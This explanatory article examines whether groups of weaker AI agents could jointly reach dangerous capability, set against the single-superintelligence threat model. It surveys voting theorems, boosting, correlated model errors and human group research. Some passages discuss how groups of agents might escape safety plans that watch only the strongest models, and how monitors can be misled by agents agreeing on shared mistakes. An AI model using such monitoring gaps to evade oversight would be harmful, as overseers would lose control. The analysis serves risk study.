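# Collective capability in groups of AI systems and the threat model of a single superintelligence

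## What is being claimed, and what it is set against

In research on artificial intelligence, collective capability means what a group of AI agents can do together, measured on the same scale as what each member can do alone. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. Developers already run agents in teams, and some researchers argue that many agents, each too weak to be dangerous alone, could together reach capabilities that none of them has. Writers who warn of catastrophe from AI have mostly had in mind a single machine, far more capable than any human, with goals of its own. If a group of less capable systems can also be dangerous, people who watch for a single powerful machine may miss the danger.

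A financial report makes a good concrete case. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe four agents that write one between them. Agent A is an orchestrator, which means that it divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and pulls figures such as revenue and net income out of the filings. Agent D can run code, and it uses the figures and the news to work out trends. Agent A then turns all this into a summary. The team can do financial analysis and no member can. Tomašev and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, without test results, in support of what they call patchwork AGI: general intelligence that appears first in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,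 is their term for a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform.)

### A definition without a budget

The idea fits into one inequality, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, wrote down for a study of agents on a social platform. Let fᵢ(x) stand for the output of agent i when it works alone on an input x, and let g stand for the output of the group. The group's output depends on its members and also on the interaction structure I, which covers who reads whose work and who replies to whom. The group shows collective intelligence when

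g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

or in words, when its result is better than the best result any member gets alone. Nothing in this depends on how the agents reason. It takes only a shared scale on which to score groups and individuals. Li and colleagues add that the group must work without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, since they wanted to know what happens when agents meet freely. That condition would rule out the financial-report team, which has an orchestrator by design. The inequality makes just as much sense without it.

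What the inequality lacks is any mention of cost. Suppose that five copies of a model each solve a certain kind of problem three times in ten, that their failures are independent, and that a verifier is at hand. A verifier is anything that can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker or a software test. All five copies fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the group solves 83% of the problems and its best member 30%. By the definition this is a large gain. But one copy that tried five times would also solve 83%, for the same money. The copies never read each other's work, and all that anyone has added is four more attempts. (On any single problem, in fact, the group just hands in the answer of whichever copy got it right, so it equals the maximum and never exceeds it. The gain shows up only in the average over many problems.)

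Assessing what a group has achieved therefore requires three comparisons. A group passes the *best-member test* if it does better than its best member working alone with that member's usual budget. It passes the *equal-budget test* if it does better than one member given the group's whole computing budget. A group of weaker systems passes the *strongest-system test* if it does better than the strongest single system available. The five copies pass the best-member test and tie on the equal-budget test. Their score of 83% would pass the strongest-system test if the strongest single system scored 70%, but not if it scored 90%.

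These comparisons address different concerns. The equal-budget test shows whether organisation adds anything. The best-member test matters to someone who tests models one at a time before release, even if the whole gain comes from extra computation, because a user who buys that computation gets a capability that the pre-release tests missed. The strongest-system test is relevant to whether it is enough to monitor the most capable model in the world.

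A chess game from 1999 shows how the answers can differ. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an internet game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, and a team in which more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth master advised it, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. In Yudkowsky's judgement, the team played far above the level of its best individual players, but it lost after four months and sixty-two moves. The team therefore passed the best-member test and failed the strongest-system test, though the second result is weaker because, according to a footnote, Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game. Nobody could have run the equal-budget test, which would have meant giving one player the thinking time of thousands,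 but it is much easier to arrange with an AI agent.

### Four ways for a group to gain

A group of agents can gain capability by making more attempts, doing more work in the same time, combining complementary skills or tools, and sharing a larger memory. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a similar list for human groups. The comparison with a single agent depends on whether that agent could get the same gain by running for longer.

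A single model could usually match the group if it made more attempts, as with the five copies above. Where there is no verifier, a group can still gain from averaging because, as AI Impacts notes, random errors tend to cancel out, but one model can also answer a question twenty times and average its own answers. The exception is a group of different models. If one model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts don't help, but a model with different training may not make that mistake.

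A group can do more work than a single agent in the same time. In AI Impacts' example, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, though one therapist with ten times as long could see them all. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding trade-off for AI agents as one between speed and the total number of tokens used, tokens being the fragments of words that models read and write. Speed can be worth the extra tokens, for instance to an attacker who must get into a network before its owner fixes a vulnerability. The equal-budget test counts computation but not time, so a group might do worse on it than a single agent and still be more dangerous.

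Complementary skills and tools are different, because no amount of extra time will give an agent a tool it lacks. Similarly, the hospital offers more kinds of treatment than any one person in it could. In the financial-report example, however, the agents differ largely in their tools, since one has a search engine and another can run code. If an engineer gave Agent A all of these tools, it might be able to write the report alone. The example is more convincing if Agent C reads filings well because of specialised training, which is harder to transfer than a search engine, or if the tools belong to different owners who would not share them. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialisation through training to spread because a general frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

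Shared memory falls somewhere between. A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, and Tomašev and colleagues count this among the bottlenecks that a group can get around. Four agents that each read a different set of filings can together take in more text at once than any one of them could. An agent working alone can go through the same filings in turn, keep notes and look them up later. Genewein and colleagues treat retrieval from a large external store as a kind of working memory that a single system can update as it goes. Notes lose detail, but so do the messages that agents send each other, and it is hard to say in general which loss is worse.

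*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a stronger argument that groups have no advantage in principle. A group needs a task that breaks into parallel parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any single part as quickly as a faster individual would. An individual of comparable speed could therefore do at least as well as a group on anything the group can do. The guide raises the counterexample that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that one fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

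The answer works for approaches, but less well for knowledge that the fast system never acquired or access that nobody gave it. A copy of a model that thinks ten times as fast also may not be for sale, whereas running ten more copies only requires renting more chips. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that the speed at which a chip carries out steps one after another had barely risen since 2004. It is always possible to run an agent for ten times as long instead, but the results then arrive ten times as late.

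How much of this matters today depends on how specialised the members of real groups are. Genewein and colleagues think they are often not very specialised. The usual "specialist" is a general model with a different prompt. They conclude that the efficiency gains of current AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation, and they leave open whether that will last. If they are right, one agent with enough time could match a good part of what groups now achieve, and the equal-budget test should be hard to pass.

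### The single machine

The argument about a single superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not intend the paper mainly as a warning.

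Yudkowsky restated the argument as a question about returns on investment, with a nuclear pile as the model. The reaction in a pile grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron brings about, is above one, and dies away if k is below one. Similarly, an AI that improves itself might find that each improvement makes the next one harder to get, or that each one yields more than enough to achieve the next. In the second case, it could pull far ahead of everyone else in a short time. Whether that would be good or bad depends, in his view, on the AI's goals. The single-superintelligence picture is the bad case, in which one system far more capable than humans, with goals of its own, causes the catastrophe. That one system could also be a well-coordinated group of agents, which Yudkowsky includes by writing of smarter-than-human "agencies".

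Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularize the idea of a single superintelligence, also considered groups early on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and allowed that it might run on an ensemble of networked computers. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he thought that, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

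By 2014 Bostrom had made groups one of the three forms of superintelligence distinguished in *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, somewhat as human thought is beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly.

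To count as a collective superintelligence, a group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the book's definition as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Existing companies fall far short of this. A wide range of groups can do what none of their members can and still be far from superintelligent, and the claim about many weak agents is mostly about these groups. Such a group could be dangerous without surpassing humanity in every field, if it were good enough at one sufficiently harmful task.

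### Weak members and strong members

A system is "weak" at a particular task if it fails that task when it works alone. The same model can therefore be weak at proving a certain theorem and strong at nearly everything a lawyer does. It also helps to know what the model is being compared with, such as a human expert or the best model on the market.

Tomašev and colleagues consider groups whose members are below the level of AGI but reach it together. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a great many AGIs, each roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, could add up to artificial superintelligence. They also define superintelligence by comparison with a group. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. In their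 usage, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and share an author, Matija Franklin, so they are not independent support for the idea that groups matter.

Much of the recent evidence comes from groups of strong systems, often many copies of a company's best model. The strongest-system test adds nothing separate for such a group, because its best member is already the strongest system available. The remaining tests are whether the group beats one copy, and whether it beats one copy given the same total budget. Success on these tests shows that combining strong systems can extend the frontier of capability. It does not show that a thousand copies of a cheap, older model could reach the current frontier, the result that would most trouble anyone whose safety plan consists of watching the few most capable systems.

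## Theorems about combining weak parts

Whether many weak systems could match a strong one is partly a mathematical question. Mathematicians have proved several encouraging results, the oldest in 1785, but each holds only under certain conditions. The most common condition is that members make their mistakes independently of each other, and this is the condition that groups of language models satisfy least well.

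### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group voting on two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his conclusion is that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one. This follows from the law of large numbers, because in a large group the share of correct votes is almost certainly close to p, and therefore above one half.

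The effect is large even for mediocre voters. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, so they would pass the strongest-system test against an expert who is right 95% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A system that is weak at a task may well be right less than half the time.

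The accuracy each voter needs can be lower when there are more than two options. If all wrong answers are equally popular, the threshold for a vote among K options is 1/K, according to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026). Voters who are right 30% of the time on four-option questions would then converge on the right answer as the group grows, because each wrong option gets only about 23% of the votes. But if half of the voters who are wrong choose the same wrong answer, that answer gets 35% and wins.

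### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A vote settles one question, but most useful work is a chain of steps in which small errors compound. If each step is independent and succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule that a chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable step if the result is right only when every step is. Dividing a task therefore helps only if the parts are easier than the whole, or if something corrects errors along the way.

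The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to correct them. In lectures that he published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same input to three copies of a machine and taking the majority result. If each copy errs independently with probability η, the majority errs when at least two copies do, which has probability

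3η² − 2η³

For η = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. A chain of 1,000 steps with such a vote at every step succeeds about 74% of the time.

The 74% assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails. Von Neumann did not assume this. If the voting component errs with probability ε, the error after the vote is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), which cannot fall below ε. If ε is also 1%, a vote after each step leaves an error of 1.03%, slightly worse than no vote. He therefore triplicated the voting components too, so that the next round of voting can correct a mistake in this one. The error then stops growing with the length of the chain and settles a little above that of a single component, at about 10% if components fail 8% of the time. This works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that level, the error drifts towards 50%, however good the inputs were. His rigorous construction required ε to be below 0.73%.

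The procedure also needed a very large number of components. The number roughly triples with each step added to the chain, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical. He then developed a design that needs fewer components and carries every signal on a bundle of lines. From time to time, a bundle passes through a "restoring organ", which takes majorities among groups of three lines. A bundle with 21% of its lines wrong comes out with about 12% wrong, and further passes bring the error close to zero. The lines have to be shuffled between passes, because lines that came out of the same vote carry the same error and would form a wrong majority if they were grouped together again.

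AI agents have an advantage over von Neumann's components because ordinary software can count identical answers almost without error. The 74% is therefore closer to their situation than the 1.03%, and language models have since completed a task of more than a million steps by voting at every step. If the answers are essays or plans, software can't count them, so another model has to judge which is best. The judge's error rate then limits the group as ε does.

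### Repeated attempts

With a verifier, members who are usually wrong can still be valuable, as in the earlier example of five copies of a model. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. Without a verifier, though, the group has no way to identify the roughly five correct answers among the 500.

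Many verifiers make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when right answers are rare. Aksu derives a rule for this in terms of odds. Let β be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer and α the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α. An answer with a 1% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose the verifier accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds by 99, making them even, so an answer that has passed a "99% accurate" check is still as likely to be wrong as right. Of the 500 attempts, about five right answers and five wrong ones get through. A second check of the same quality would raise the probability to 99%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A proof checker has an α of practically zero, so one check is enough.

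The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the model has a 1% chance of solving each problem. If the model instead always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 1%, but it still solves only 1% of the problems after 500 attempts at each.

### Boosting

One machine learning theorem has a title that sounds like the claim about weak agents. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing could always be turned into one that is almost never wrong. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it could. The natural approach, running the algorithm many times and taking a majority vote, had already run into difficulty because every run could learn the same thing. Schapire's method, now known as boosting, chooses the examples for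 each run so that the algorithm has to learn something new.

Suppose that the algorithm learns to sort examples into two classes, and that the rules it produces are wrong on at most a fraction a of cases, where a is just under one half. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on ordinary examples. Call the resulting rule h₁.
2. Prepare a new stream of examples by flipping a coin each time. On heads, wait for an example that h₁ classifies correctly, and on tails, for one that it gets wrong. On this stream h₁ is no better than guessing, so a rule that does beat guessing must contain something that h₁ lacks. Run the algorithm on the stream to get h₂.
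3. Keep only the examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and run the algorithm on those to get h₃.
4. To classify a new case, use the answer of h₁ and h₂ if they agree, and the answer of h₃ if they don't.

The combined rule is wrong on at most 3a² − 2a³ of cases. The same formula applies to three independent copies of a machine, but Schapire did not have to assume independence, because his choice of examples guarantees the bound without it. An error of 40% falls to 35%. The combined rule can then be used as a component in the same construction. After six rounds, which take at most 729 simple rules, the error is about 0.2%.

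A weak learner in Schapire's sense must do slightly better than guessing on every possible distribution of examples, including one made up entirely of the cases its earlier rules got wrong. An algorithm that is right 51% of the time because it handles the easy cases and fails on the hard ones does not qualify. This condition is essential because Kearns and Valiant had found a class of problems on which, with one fixed distribution of examples, an algorithm can learn to do slightly better than chance but not much better. Boosting therefore cannot help a language model with a kind of problem it always fails. It also requires training examples with known answers.

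### Diversity and ability

Votes and boosting combine finished answers, but agents can also continue each other's unfinished work. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled agents that search for a good solution. Each agent has a heuristic, a rule for getting from one candidate solution to a better one, and stops when the heuristic finds no improvement. *The Logic of Diversity* describes the group as agents taking turns, each starting where the last one stopped. An agent with a different heuristic can often improve on the solution where the previous agent got stuck.

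In Hong and Page's simulations, randomly chosen groups of 10, 20 and even 40 agents did better on average than groups of the best individual performers, as the University of Michigan's newspaper reported in The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*. Their explanation was that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble each other, so they get stuck in the same places. Page, in *Making the Difference*, distinguishes this kind of gain from a portfolio effect, in which a group does well because one of its many bets pays off. If he is right, the gain would survive the equal-budget test in cases where repeated attempts would not. An agent with one heuristic that has ten times as long to search stays stuck where it was. (An agent that had learned all the heuristics would not.)

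Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a sufficiently large random team almost surely beats an equally large team of the top individual performers if the pool of candidates is large enough. The assumptions are that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent can reach the best solution from every starting point, that from any solution except the best, some agent in the population can find an improvement, and that one agent is the best performer on average.

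The proof is less impressive than the conclusion because it compares a team that is almost certain to find the best solution with a team made up of copies of one agent. A large random team almost certainly includes every kind of agent. The theorem assumes that such a team can improve on any solution but the best, so it always reaches the best. A huge pool also contains many copies of the best individual agent, so the team of top performers consists only of those copies. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presented them as a misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. She also thought that the simulation results were explained by the randomness of the winning teams, not their diversity. Defenders of the result have answered that random selection helps there because it brings different heuristics into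 the team.

The reply is reasonable, but it gives no way to predict when the effect will occur. The simulations gave each solution a random value, unrelated to the values of its neighbours. On smoother landscapes, where similar solutions are about equally good and expertise carries over from one problem to the next, the team of best performers wins, although a larger stock of heuristics can restore the random team's advantage. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. In any case, Hong and Page's random team defeats a team of near-duplicates, not a single strong system such as I. J. Good's machine. A thousand copies of one language model can fairly be described as a team of near-duplicates.

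### The effective number of voters

Condorcet's and von Neumann's results and the formula for repeated attempts all rely on independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who don't talk to each other may still not be independent, because a common cause can make them err together. For example, jurors who vote in secret have all heard the same lying witness, and language models that never communicate were trained on mostly the same internet text.

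How much does this cost? Suppose that n voters are each right with probability p, and that the correlation between any two of them is r, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 that they are always right or wrong together. Write 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each vote has variance p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters adds a covariance of r·p(1 − p). As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the variance of the share of right votes is then

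(1/n²) · [n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·r·p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, 100 voters count as 100/30.7, or about three, and a million voters still count as about three. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of language models.

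Voters with an effective number of three may still do better than three independent voters, because the effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, while a majority's accuracy depends on how often that share exceeds one half. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with voters who sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise vote independently. For example, 101 voters who are right 60% of the time on average, with a correlation of 1/6, have an effective number of 5.7. If they all copy one answer on a sixth of the questions, their majority is right 92% of the time. The average and correlation are the same if they are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, but then the majority is right 80% of the time. They are also the same if the voters are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other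 half, but then the majority is right only 51% of the time, less often than a single voter. The approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats correlated voters as a smaller number of independent ones, would give about 69% in all three cases.

A group's accuracy therefore depends on how often its typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. On such questions, enlarging the group makes a wrong answer more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic tension in jury theorems. Voters become independent once we fix everything that influences them all, such as the evidence, but some evidence will be misleading, and most voters are wrong when it is.

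### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of measurements. It compares the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions, in cases where two models were both wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this probably reflects the questions, since examiners write wrong options to be tempting. But the rate also varied with the models being compared. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

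Having the best models vote may do little to extend the frontier, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have reached about 94%. The panel failed the best-member test on two similar datasets, where the best model scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% and 91.2% to its 88.7%.

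People often disagree about sentences like these, so a model marked wrong may just have sided with a minority. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were equivalent to only two independent voters on another test with definite answers. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

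All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that someone monitoring a group of agents sees the same thing whether the agents have confirmed each other's work or are all wrong.

Kohli's data also show that a group's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its answers. The nine models were all wrong on the same pair only 5.1% of the time, so a perfect verifier could have found a right answer among their votes for about 95% of the pairs. That result is unremarkable with three possible labels, since three different guesses always include the right one. On open-ended problems with a verifier, however, shared mistakes do less damage than in a vote, because only one member has to get the answer right.

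Other studies have also found that a panel of models is worth fewer independent votes than it has members. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent voters. They used the same collections of sentences as Kohli, so this is not fully separate evidence. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

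*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure is harder to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistaken belief. The three models were also old, such as GPT-4o.

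Majority voting can improve accuracy even when the voters' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same model but given different examples or context. Individually, they were right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. About a quarter of each classifier's errors were unique to it, which was enough for the vote to beat the best classifier by one percentage point.

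Selection can help too. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, choosing replacements that kept accuracy up and made the panel more diverse. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels improved by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This is the mechanism Hong and Page described, working in a real group of models. The effect is small, though, and choosing and scoring panels on the same questions can exaggerate a gain of that size.

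Most of these measurements used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found has continued, they share more of the mistakes that remain.

### Tasks that cannot be split and insights that nobody has

All of these theorems assume that someone has already put the task into a convenient form. Condorcet's voters choose between options they are given. Von Neumann's method makes a circuit reliable, but someone has to design the circuit first. For many hard tasks, producing the equivalent of that design is most of the work. An engineer who could divide "find a flaw in this cipher" into a thousand steps, each easy enough for a weak model, would already know roughly where the flaw was. Other tasks are hard to divide because their parts constrain each other. Ten agents can each draft a chapter of a novel,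 but if the ending depends on a detail in every chapter, some agent has to keep track of the whole plot.

These methods also cannot supply an idea that is out of every member's reach. If each attempt has zero chance of success, more attempts do not help. Hong and Page assume that wherever the other agents get stuck, some agent can make progress. Aksu adds that, averaged over all possible families of problems, no way of organising solvers beats the solver it is made of. When an arrangement does help, it is because it suits that particular kind of problem.

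A group can also produce the right idea and fail to recognise it. If one voter in 101 sees the answer and the others share a plausible misconception, the majority rejects the right answer. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test can confirm the lone voter's answer. No such check exists for choosing a research programme, where a good proposal and a bad one may look equally convincing for years.

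The theorems may be too pessimistic because they treat each member's abilities as fixed, so a group can only select, average or pass on what its members produce. But if one agent knows that a door is unlocked and another knows what is behind it, neither can act on the opportunity alone, and a single message lets both see it. A remark can also make its reader think of something that neither party had in mind. The theorems don't predict how often this happens among people or language models, so finding out requires experiments.

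## Evidence from human groups and from inside reasoning models

Some researchers treat human history as a guide to what groups of AI systems will do. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation and that the next one will too. They call the vision of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

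### Earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues begin their history with primates, whose intelligence they say grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that shared intelligence into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. They see language models, which learn from an enormous record of people communicating, as the latest step. After that they expect a society of billions of people and hundreds of billions of agents. They think governments that prepare for a "monolithic singularity" may be trying to prevent a technology that will never exist.

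The primate example fits the argument badly. It rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved larger brains to cope with life in larger groups. If that is right, group life created the pressure, but the gain in intelligence came from better individual brains. Language, writing and law are better examples. But human brains hardly changed over the last few thousand years, which explains why the major advances of that period were social. AI developers can improve the individual model and the organisation of the group at the same time, and history gives little guidance on which will yield more.

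### A general factor in group performance

Evans and colleagues also cite research on whether a group can have something like an IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single factor, g, which usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and did a typing task, then played checkers against a computer.

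Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and a single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called c, accounted for 43% of the variation. A group's c score also predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. Checkers performance had a correlation of 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member, both too low to distinguish from chance in 40 groups. A second study, with 152 groups and an architectural design task, gave similar results. In the two studies combined, c had a correlation of 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member, so that person's score explained less than 4% of the variation in c between groups. Groups had a higher c when their members shared speaking turns more equally, and when their members were better at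 reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

Other psychologists dispute almost every part of this. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and concluded that the general factor explains little of how groups perform on many of the tasks. Squaring the correlations in the first study shows that c accounts for 74% of the variation in visual puzzles and 64% in typing, but only 18% in moral judgement and 14% in brainstorming. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Such groups would do badly at everything, which would make the tasks look more closely related than they are. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support this explanation, though they agreed that the measures need improvement.

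Bates and Gupta (2017) challenged the idea that a group's performance has little to do with its members' intelligence. In their three studies of 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) quotes this figure in its review of the dispute.

The largest analysis supports Woolley. Riedl and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found a factor that accounted for 44% of the variation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Woolley's employer, how a group collaborated was about twice as important as its members' skill for predicting its c. But all 22 studies came from the same circle of researchers and used that circle's own set of tests. Rowe and colleagues call this a major limitation and add that most other published attempts to test the claim have departed from the original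 conclusions. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, but that is too few groups to settle the question. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since returned to a data set of 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and now favour a hierarchical model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning.

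Groups seem to differ in how well they perform across tasks, but it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from their members. Either way, the result does not bear directly on the best-member test, because a factor like c ranks groups against each other, and the highest-ranked group could still do worse than its best member working alone. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people do the architectural design task by themselves, which would have allowed a comparison, but their article uses those scores only to show that individual intelligence predicts individual performance. If they are right about people, and the same holds for AI agents, a developer who tested each model alone would learn rather little about how well the team would do.

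### The collective brain

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* sets out the fuller theory behind the claim about culture. In this theory, societies form "collective brains", and an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. Most people understand only a small part of the technology they use, but useful techniques can still accumulate as long as people tend to copy what works.

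The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put the role of numbers into a model in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount β, and in a large population someone is likely to surpass the original by luck or insight. In each generation the average skill then changes by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

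where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill accumulates if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. When α is seven times β, the turning point is about 600 people. Henrich suggested that the people of Tasmania lost some of their technology because rising seas cut them off from the mainland and left too few learners in contact with each other.

Even in this model, each generation's progress grows only logarithmically with the number of learners, so going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 adds no more than going from 100 to 1,000.

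Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, using the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of parts. In an example from the science writer Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Islands with small populations had simpler tools. But ten societies are a small sample, and Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither these data nor the Tasmanian record supports Henrich's model.

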